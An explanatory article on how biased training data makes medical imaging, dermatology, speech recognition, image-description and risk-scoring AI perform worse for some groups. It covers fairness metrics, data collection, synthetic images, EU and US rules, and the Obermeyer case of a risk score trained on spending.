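# How biased training data makes healthcare and assistive AI work less well for some groups, and what can be done about it

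## How unequal performance is defined and measured

AI systems read medical images, estimate patients' risk of disease, answer medical questions, transcribe speech and describe photographs to blind people. Many make more errors for some groups than for others. These groups may differ by race, sex, age, income, accent or disability. The group gap is the difference in a model's error rate or accuracy between two groups. Researchers trace much of this gap to the models' training data, though they disagree about what most needs fixing.

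### The systems and their errors

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no finding", to an image such as a chest X-ray. A hospital may use one for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. If the classifier labels a sick patient healthy, that patient waits longer for a doctor. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, consider this error potentially worse than naming the wrong disease, because a patient given the wrong disease label still sees a clinician who can correct it.

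A risk score returns a probability. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. An estimate that is too low can lead to conservative surgery for a woman with cancer, while one that is too high can lead to advanced surgery for a woman who did not need it.

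A clinical language model may summarise a record, answer a patient's question or suggest how soon someone should see a doctor. Its errors appear in fluent text, which may omit a warning or advise a patient to wait when they should go to hospital. It may also give different advice to two patients with the same symptoms. Researchers check for this with an identity-swap test, in which they give the model the same case twice and change only the patient's stated or implied identity.

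Speech recognition software turns speech into text, whether for a doctor dictating notes or a disabled person controlling a phone by voice. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reviewed 32 studies of such software in clinical documentation. Common mistakes in radiology included swapping left and right and writing "one" for "none". Google and Amazon systems got sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, and such a sound may be a patient's whole answer in a consultation. Errors also harm users' dignity. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that failures of voice technology left African American users feeling like outsiders.

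Image-description tools tell blind and low-vision people what is in a camera's view. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 such people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. The app's first descriptions were nearly always accurate, but 22.2% of its answers to users' questions were wrong. Some errors were small but serious, such as giving 100 mg instead of 200 mg for a medicine label. Users still rated the app trustworthy, at 3.76 out of 5. They had little basis for judging its accuracy because, as *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) points out, blind users cannot independently confirm what such a tool tells them.

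In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of the products in clean photographs and 75% in photographs that were blurred, rotated or badly framed. This is a difference between photographs, but it becomes a gap between groups because such flaws are common in the pictures that blind people take.

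### What a model learns from

A model learns from training data, a large set of examples that usually pair an input, such as an X-ray, with a label, the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its answers come close to the labels. Developers then measure its performance on test data, examples kept out of training. Suresh and Guttag (2019) warn in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that test data can lack the same kinds of examples as training data, in which case a performance gap between groups may never show up.

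Labels are less reliable than they seem. Software extracted most of the labels in the large public chest X-ray collections from radiologists' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed in 2021 that nobody had examined how well that software worked for different groups of patients.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all examples regardless of group, so a small group has little weight in the average. This remains true when the dataset is perfectly representative. Suresh and Guttag note that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of such a dataset, and the model will probably still be less reliable for it. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compares ten methods for reducing bias in medical imaging against an ERM baseline.

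A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data, which need not be labelled, and that developers then adapt to many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on CheXzero, a foundation model for chest X-rays. CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and a user can ask it in words whether a patient has a given disease. Yang and colleagues found larger gaps between groups in its diagnoses than in those of three radiologists who read the same images, even though training without labels in theory leaves less room for human labelling bias.

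Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A variant that needs less computation keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of new weights, called an adapter.

### Counting errors

For a yes-or-no question, each patient falls into one of four boxes. A true positive is a sick patient whom the model flags, and a false negative is a sick patient whom it misses. A false positive is a healthy patient whom it flags, and a true negative is a healthy patient whom it leaves alone. Two rates follow:

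sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model finds. The false-negative rate is the share that it misses, which equals 1 minus the sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags.

Van Calster and colleagues calculate these figures for ADNEX using data on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The model flagged 414 of the 434, a sensitivity of 95%. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours, a false-positive rate of 36%. This rate is high because the model flagged any woman whose estimated probability of cancer was at least 10%. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every necessary one, on the view that missing a cancer is worse. A higher threshold would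 flag fewer women with benign tumours but miss more cancers. A gap between groups in either rate may therefore shrink or grow when the threshold changes.

The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does away with the threshold:

AUROC = probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would reach the 10% threshold. Two groups can therefore have equal AUROCs even if the model understates the risk of everyone in one of them.

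Researchers can detect that fault by checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk will turn out to have the disease. The crudest check divides the number of observed cases by the number the model predicted. For ADNEX the result was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. A finer check plots predicted risk against observed risk, which researchers can do separately for each group.

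One label turns the vocabulary upside down. Chest X-ray models often include "no finding", which means that the model has detected no disease. A "positive" is then a declaration of health, a false positive is a missed illness, and the false-positive rate becomes:

sick patients whom the model declares healthy / all sick patients

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues use the term "underdiagnosis rate" for the share of sick people whom a model misses. Yang and colleagues measure these misses with the false-negative rate for each named disease and the false-positive rate for "no finding".

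Speech recognition has its own measure, the word error rate. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), a paper on speech that impaired muscle control makes hard to understand, gives the standard formula:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D the number of missing words (deletions), I the number of added words (insertions) and N the number of words the person spoke. The error rate can exceed 100% if a recogniser adds long passages that were never spoken, so the paper caps each recording's rate at 100% before averaging.

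Word error rate counts every error the same. If a patient says "no pain in the left leg", a transcript that replaces "left" with "right" has one wrong word in six, an error rate of 17%. Replacing "the" with "that" gives the same rate. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) criticizes the measure because it does not show which mistakes have consequences in a clinic or a court.

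Studies disagree about whether speech recognisers work worse for women or for men. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this disagreement to method. They recommend calculating each speaker's average error rate, then averaging those rates across the group, so that one talkative person does not dominate the result. They also warn that groups may differ in more than one way. In one dataset, men had twice the error rate of women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American, and the analysts had not separated the effects of gender and race.

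### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 sick patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and finds 855 of those in group A and 75 of those in group B. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it finds, is high overall at 93% (930 of 1,000), but it is 95% for group A and 75% for group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Group B makes up a tenth of the patients but more than a third of those the model misses (25 of 70).

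The figure for group B is also less certain. With 100 patients, a measured sensitivity of 75% is compatible with a true value from about 66% to 82%, while the range for group A is roughly 93% to 96%. Real test sets often have even fewer patients per group. In one of the X-ray collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used, patients over 80 appeared to be the most underdiagnosed age group, contrary to the pattern elsewhere, but that estimate was based on only 37 images. For speech recognition, Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference in word error rate requires about 35 speakers per group under typical conditions, and that adding more recordings of the same few people helps only up to a point.

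### Three standards of fairness

Measuring a gap does not settle what a fair model would look like. One standard asks for equal error rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gave it a formal definition under the name equalised odds:

P(model flags patient | group A, true state y) = P(model flags patient | group B, true state y)

This standard must hold for both sick and healthy patients, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate must each be the same in both groups. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score for this by adding the difference between the highest and lowest false-positive rates among the groups to the same difference for false-negative rates. The paper uses the sum only for screening and reports both parts, because a missed illness may delay treatment, while a false alarm causes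 anxiety and needless tests.

Equal calibration is a different demand. A predicted risk should mean the same thing whoever the patient is:

P(patient is sick | predicted risk r, group A) = P(patient is sick | predicted risk r, group B) = r

If a model's risk scores are calibrated within each group, about 20% of patients who receive a score of 20% have the illness, whichever group they belong to. A doctor can then act on the score without adjusting it for the patient's group. When an illness is more common in one group than in another, a model generally cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates across groups.

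The remaining standard looks for the best result for the worst-served group, and researchers call it max-min or minimax fairness. Of all available models, one chooses the model *h* that achieves

max over *h* of [ min over groups *g* of U(*g*, *h*) ]

where U is how well the model does for a group, for instance its sensitivity. The example above shows how far this can diverge from equality. Suppose the developers could replace their model with either of two others:

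| Model | Found in group A (of 900) | Found in group B (of 100) | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 (95%) | 75 (75%) | 20 points |
| First alternative | 675 (75%) | 75 (75%) | 0 points |
| Second alternative | 846 (94%) | 85 (85%) | 9 points |

The first alternative fully satisfies equal sensitivity, but it misses 180 more sick people than the original and helps nobody. Closing a group gap by making results worse for the better-served group, without helping the other, is called levelling down. Under the max-min standard, the second alternative is best. It leaves a gap, but it finds ten more patients in group B and nine fewer in group A.

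Zong and colleagues think the choice of fairness criterion should depend on how the model is used. They favour equality between groups when patients compete for scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds. For diagnosis, they think max-min fairness, which maximises performance for the worst-off group, may be more appropriate. This seems right, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) likewise argues that a medical model should come as close to fairness as it can without unnecessary harm, and should leave any further equalising to policymakers.

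Martinez and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels are trustworthy, and all three standards depend on this assumption. If doctors missed an illness in patients from group B, the records list those patients as healthy, and a model that also misses the illness will be scored as correct.

### From data to gap

Training data can cause a performance gap in several ways. Under-representation means that the data has too few examples from a group for the model to learns its cases well. Label bias means that the training answers are wrong or skewed for one group, for example because doctors under-diagnosed its members. Faulty measurement means that a recorded quantity tracks the real one less closely for some people. This is a particular danger with a proxy target, which is a measurable quantity, such as cost, that a model learns to predict in place of the thing wanted, such as illness. A shortcut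 is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without a medical reason, such as signs of a patient's race or hospital. Language models also learn associations from text, where a disease or character trait may appear beside one kind of person more often than the facts warrant.

The remedy for unequal performance depends on its cause. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and she fixes the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates female job candidates too low. He also collects more women's records, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

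Researchers disagree about what to fix first. Some would collect more and better examples of the people whom current datasets leave out. Others would start with the labels and measurements, arguing that a model given more examples with wrong answers will only learn the same error again. Still others would change the training method. They argue that a model trained to minimise average error tends to do worse on small groups, so the training objective itself should include a safeguard for them.

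Another view is that speech and image tools should adapt to the individual user, because a general dataset is unlikely to cover one person's speech impairment or way of holding a camera. Others expect general-purpose models to serve patients more evenly once developers have fine-tuned them on medical data.

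## The case for better data on missing groups

When a model misses skin cancer on dark skin, people who build medical datasets tend to ask first how many pictures of dark skin it learned from, and the answer is usually very few. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, pooled 29 public collections of skin images, with more than 1.1 million pictures, and estimated that dark skin appears in 5.8% of the pictures. They estimated that people with dark skin make up 43.8% of those who visit dermatologists worldwide. Children account for 3.0% of the pictures and an estimated 31.2% of dermatology patients. Other fields have similar gaps. Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, cite an audit that puts the Global South's share of the major medical datasets below 0.7%. Recordings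 of impaired speech and photographs taken by blind people are also scarce.

On this view, a model works less well for some groups mostly because it was trained on too few examples of those patients to learn what illness looks like in them. The labels may otherwise be accurate and the training method standard. Adding examples should close the gap without making the model worse for the patients it already serves well.

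### Why training neglects a small group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. That average splits by group:

average loss = (A's share of the data × A's loss) + (B's share of the data × B's loss)

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, and take each group's error rate as its loss. Some adjustment to the model would lower A's error by 1 percentage point and raise B's by 5. The average then changes by:

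0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+5) = −0.4

Training makes this adjustment, although B loses five times as much as A gains. If the two groups had equal shares of the data, the same sum would be +2, and training would not make the adjustment. The gains and losses cancel out when B makes up a sixth of the data.

A large network can often improve on both groups at once, which avoids this trade-off, but group B still has too few examples. Developers could even out the weights by counting each of its examples nine times during training, a method called resampling. But melanomas vary, and nine copies of one photograph still show only one patient's melanoma, so dataset builders want new patients.

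Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, tested the effect of under-representation. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 diseases using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Women's X-rays made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. Each training set had 48,568 images, and the men's and women's images contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differences in disease rates between the sexes could not explain the results. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with new random splits and tested each model on men and women separately.

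Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUROC across all the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. The pattern held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford. Models trained on a balanced set performed about as well on women as models trained only on women, even though the balanced set had half as many images of women. The same was true for men.

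This is strong evidence that under-representation can cause a gap, but weaker evidence that a shortage of women caused the gaps in real chest X-ray models. ChestX-ray14 is 56.5% male and CheXpert about 60%, so both are much closer to balanced than the three-to-one ratio at which Larrazabal and colleagues found a loss in performance.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

Dark skin is much rarer in skin image collections than women are in X-ray collections. To measure the consequences, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy result, for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They sorted patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest skin) to type VI (darkest). They then matched the 207 images of types V and VI with 208 images of types I and II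 by diagnosis, age, sex and date.

They then ran three existing models on the photographs: ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a model trained on a public collection called HAM10000. The models had reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their own test data, but reached only 0.65, 0.56 and 0.67 on the Stanford photographs. All three did worse on dark skin than on light skin. DeepDerm found 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, while ModelDerm found 41% and 12%.

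Next, Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned the two models whose weights they had. They trained on 60% of the new images, used 20% to choose the final version and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
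| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures are AUROCs. The gap closed because results improved more on dark skin than on light skin, where they also rose. Changing the training method without adding images did not produce a comparable improvement. Three methods meant to protect weaker groups left DeepDerm with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin, no better than guessing. Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that the missing images were the problem. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods because the team defined the groups to protect by image source rather than skin tone.

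The fine-tuning result also rests on few patients. Each test split held about 41 images of dark skin, about ten of them cancers, and these came from the same clinics as the training images. The light-skin and dark-skin images were also imperfectly matched. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were of common types, compared with only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. A model with no training on rare cancers would do worse on the dark-skin images even if skin colour did not affect it. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 on light skin, 0.70 on dark), but the gaps for the other two models remained.

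### Is it the skin tone or the disease?

Newer studies of skin images disagree on whether there is a gap and how large it is. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. But Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no systematic decline on darker skin. They gave GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, 460 lesions divided equally among five bands of skin tone. The correct diagnosis was among its first three guesses for 70% of lesions in the darkest band and 66% in the lightest.

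However, GPT-5.2 performed poorly at the task. Given only a dermoscopic image, a magnified view taken with a handheld skin microscope, it correctly judged whether a lesion was malignant 56% of the time. Roughly half the lesions in the set were malignant, so this was close to guessing. When a model is close to guessing for every skin tone, there is little room for a difference in accuracy between them. Its similar performance across skin tones therefore doesn't mean it is useful for patients with any of them.

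In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have blamed a shortage of dark skin in training data for errors that come from a shortage of common skin diseases. Public collections of skin images consist mainly of cancers and moles, while primary-care patients mostly have eczema, fungal infections and scabies. A model that fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema may have been trained on too few images of dark skin or too few of eczema. They report that an earlier study, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), found that the errors of one company's AI were more closely related to the type of skin condition than to the patient's demographics. That study used 2,500 cases from Stanford's remote consultation service.

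To separate the two causes, Kunwor and colleagues tested four models on two datasets. Daneshjou and colleagues' collection varies skin tone while holding disease roughly constant, and SCIN contains mostly conditions other than cancer. The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged across categories so that common ones do not dominate.

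A model trained on cancers scored 0.62 on familiar diseases but only 0.21 on SCIN. The gaps by skin tone ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, with one model performing worst for the lightest-skinned group and another for the darkest-skinned. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar disease affects performance more than skin tone does.

This is convincing for the cancer-trained model but less so for the other three, whose scores fell by only 0.16 to 0.18 on SCIN, about the size of the skin-tone gaps. For one of them, the skin-tone gap was larger than the drop on SCIN. The scales also differ. Guessing scores about 0.14 on SCIN's seven categories but 0.50 on the yes-or-no question that Kunwor and colleagues used for skin tone, so a gap of 0.14 on that question covers more of the range between guessing and a perfect score. The skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group, and Kunwor and colleagues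 call it underpowered.

Still, the finding qualifies the case for better data more than it refutes it, because missing diseases are also a gap in the data. A data collection effort that doubled the number of dark-skinned patients but photographed only their moles would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Collecting and documenting

So the choice of new images matters more than their number. Gröger and colleagues measured how much each year's new images differed from existing ones in a model's internal representation of skin pictures. In most recent years, the new images were scarcely more novel than a random sample of the old ones. Coverage of diseases on light skin kept growing slowly, while coverage on dark skin stayed near zero. Gröger and colleagues therefore recommend targeted collection, in which researchers first find the gaps and then recruit to fill them. The gaps they list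 include nail disorders and children's skin diseases, especially on darker skin.

A weakness of their audit is that very few of the 1.1 million images came with a skin type, so a model estimated it for nearly all the rest. In a check on 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another, which suggests that the estimates are rough but usable. Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the gap between 5.8% and 43.8%.

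A small, targeted collection of local data may be enough to adapt a model with broad earlier training, but it cannot make up for narrow earlier training. In Kunwor and colleagues' experiment, a model already trained on a broad range of skin images reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 on SCIN with ten labelled examples per category, slightly better than with the full training set. The cancer-trained model reached only 0.19 with the same ten examples.

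Developers can only fill gaps they know about, so datasets need documentation. The main guidance is the STANDING Together recommendations, 29 consensus items that an international group of researchers, clinicians and patient representatives published in late 2024. STANDING Together recommends that publishers of health datasets state who is in the data and who is missing, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and what biases they know of. It recommends that developers who use the data identify the groups at risk of worse results, report performance for each group, and disclose what the data cannot support.

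Much of this information does not exist. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* notes that the large skin datasets lack labels for skin tone. It adds that the Fitzpatrick scale, which most researchers use, was designed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight and does not measure colour. Documenting that a dataset contains no dark-skinned children does not make a model trained on it work better for them, but it may stop a hospital from using the model on them.

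### Synthetic images

Developers can generate synthetic images when real patients are hard to recruit. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, did this with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They first trained a generator on real images, including unlabelled ones where available. It could produce images for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, a given sex or hospital. They then generated images evenly across groups while keeping each disease as common as before, and trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

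Ktena and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of image:

- **Lymph-node tissue.** Accuracy at a hospital outside the training data rose by 48.5% in relative terms over a plain baseline. Most of this was available more cheaply, since the improvement over a model trained with simple colour changes was 3.2%.
- **Chest X-rays.** On data from another institution, average AUROC rose by 5.2% in relative terms and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.
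- **Skin.** The team cut one sex to at most 100 training examples. Synthetic images then raised sensitivity for dangerous conditions by 27.3% on similar patients and by 63.5% on Australian ones, both in relative terms.

In the skin experiment, the generator's training data included unlabelled images from the Australian source, so part of the gain came from real pictures of the new population. The generator in the X-ray experiment had no such images, so the smaller improvement there is better evidence of what synthetic images can do by themselves.

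In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues built a successor, RoentGen-v2, which generates a chest X-ray from a written prompt giving age, race, sex and a radiologist's findings. For every report in a Boston hospital's training data, they wrote eight prompts, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They used other models to check that each image matched its prompt, and 565,154 images passed.

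Moroianu and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. Adding the synthetic images to 66,000 real ones raised average AUROC across five test collections by 2.7%, compared with training on the real images alone. Training on the synthetic images first and then fine-tuning on the real ones raised it by 6.5%. This second method also narrowed the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between groups in how often the model classifies sick patients as healthy, by 19.3% on average. But large gaps remained. In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis gap among groups defined by sex and age fell from 61 percentage points to 52. In PadChest, one of the outside collections, the gap in AUROC between such groups grew slightly.

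*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, by another team, also reports smaller gaps. The AUROC difference by race was 0.013 to 0.014 for two models trained on synthetic images, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real ones. The advantage was less clear by age, where the difference was 0.017 for the models trained on synthetic images and 0.011 to 0.036 for the others.

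The main objection to synthetic data is that the generator learns from the same lopsided data. RoentGen-v2's training data included only 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, and more than a third of the prompts for Asian patients never produced an image that passed the check, accounting for 99% of all failures. When Moroianu and colleagues tested the finished classifier on the Boston data, Asian women were the only one of eight groups by sex and race whose results did not significantly improve. The method was weakest for the group with the fewest real examples, which synthetic data should help most.

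A generator can also produce the wrong mix of diseases for a group. Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, produced 10,000 images of lesions on medium and dark skin but kept the mix of diagnoses in HAM10000, a collection dominated by light-skinned patients. Changing the skin colour in the images does not make melanoma on the palms, soles and nails more common in the data, although it accounts for a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, warns that some generators under-represent dark skin or produce images too unreliable for diagnosis. Ktena and colleagues themselves recommend synthetic images only as a supplement to further data collection, with testing on real patients.

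### Costs and objections

Collecting real data places a burden on patients. A photograph of skin can remain personal even after the patient's name is removed, and *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) argues that datasets should let custodians trace each image and remove it if the patient asks. Deleting an image from an archive is feasible, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder. The burden is greater for groups with few members in a dataset, because a larger fraction of the group needs to take part and each participant is easier to recognise.

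Synthetic images only partly avoid this. Generators sometimes memorise and reproduce training examples, and Ktena and colleagues list memorisation of rare attributes and conditions among the unsolved problems. So the patients whose data a generator is most likely to expose are often the ones developers built it to help.

Some groups will stay small even if more data is collected. Dividing Daneshjou and colleagues' 48 cancers on dark skin by sex and two age bands would leave about 12 in each group, too few to train on and barely enough to test. Tests on small groups can also easily miss a real gap, which makes the results look reassuring. *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling* reports no significant gap for darker skin, but it had only 28 to 47 dark-skinned cases per test and rightly warns that failing to detect a gap does not rule one out.

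More information about each patient does not always help, either. Mehda and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zeng and colleagues in which adding every available patient attribute to the training data could make a model less fair. One plausible reason is that each attribute gives the model another possible shortcut. If most of the older patients in a dataset come from one hospital's cancer ward, a model that receives their age may rely on it and make too little use of the image. Developers need group labels to check a model's results, but they can do this without giving the model all of those labels.

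### What the law requires

European law calls for representative data, but its newest requirements do not yet apply to makers of medical AI. According to *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers of high-risk devices must use data that represent the target population and take measures against bias. Mehda and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed it. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Until then, medical device manufacturers must follow the older Medical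 Device Regulation, which Rebocho and colleagues say also calls for representative data.

Checking for bias requires records of who belongs to which group, but European data protection law normally forbids processing data on ethnic origin or health without a specific legal ground. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, supplies one by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

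The United States relies more on guidance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, encourages developers to use representative data. But according to a 2025 review that Mehda and colleagues cite, it did not require a bias evaluation for any AI device it had cleared. From May 2025, a 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Group data is easier to hold than in Europe, because the federal health privacy law lets hospitals share de-identified records without removing race or sex.

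## The case for better labels and measurements

Recruiting more patients from a neglected group helps only if the data about them is accurate. If doctors have missed a disease in many of the group's members, more records from the group will contain the same mistake. Researchers who focus on this problem want to correct the labels and measurements before recruiting more patients.

### A risk score that predicted spending

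The main example is commercial software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rank patients by how much care they are likely to need. By industry estimates, software of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

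In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the scores that one such product gave at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the product's inputs, its training target and the patients' health records, a combination that outsiders seldom get to see for a commercial system. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

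Obermeyer explains in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* that the hospital ran the software three times a year. The hospital automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Physical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Using earlier studies, the team calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

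The training target caused the gap. No hospital records "future need for care" as a number, so the developer had trained the software to predict a proxy, each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to poverty, which makes it harder to travel or take time off work, to patients' distrust of doctors, and to doctors' prejudice.

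The software's scores were about equally calibrated for the two groups on spending, but not on illness. An auditor who checked the scores only against spending, the software's training target, would therefore have wrongly judged the software fair.

The developer had also left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the bias because the inputs included past spending, procedures and type of insurance, and a patient who received little care last year will probably receive little next year. Many medical specialties have also been dropping race from their formulas, as KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes, but removing an input does not fix a badly chosen target.

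### Two equally sick patients

Two hypothetical women, Alice and Beth, each have diabetes, heart failure, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Treating either of them fully would cost $10,000 a year. Alice gets 90% of the care she needs. Beth works hourly shifts far from the clinic and gets 72%.

recorded spending = cost of the care needed × share of it received

The records show $9,000 for Alice and $7,200 for Beth. If the programme admits anyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000, it will admit Alice and turn Beth away, even if its model predicts spending perfectly. To get in, Beth would have to be sick enough to need $11,111 of care (8,000 / 0.72), which is 25% more than the $8,889 Alice would have to need (8,000 / 0.9).

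Adding a thousand more patients in Beth's position would only reinforce the model's prediction of $7,200. A training method that equalises errors between groups would not help either, because the model's error is already zero for both women. If the developer trains the model to predict the number of active conditions instead, both women score four.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues tried this remedy on the hospital's data. They trained three models, all without race, that differed only in what they were trained to predict. One predicted total spending, another avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

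| Training target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom one, even though the models differed by only a few percentage points in how much of the hospital's spending and illness they captured. A developer who looked only at those small differences could easily think the choice of target unimportant. The model trained on illness captured less of the spending, which is a drawback for a health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that care-management programmes do not lower costs overall and work mostly by preventing emergencies.

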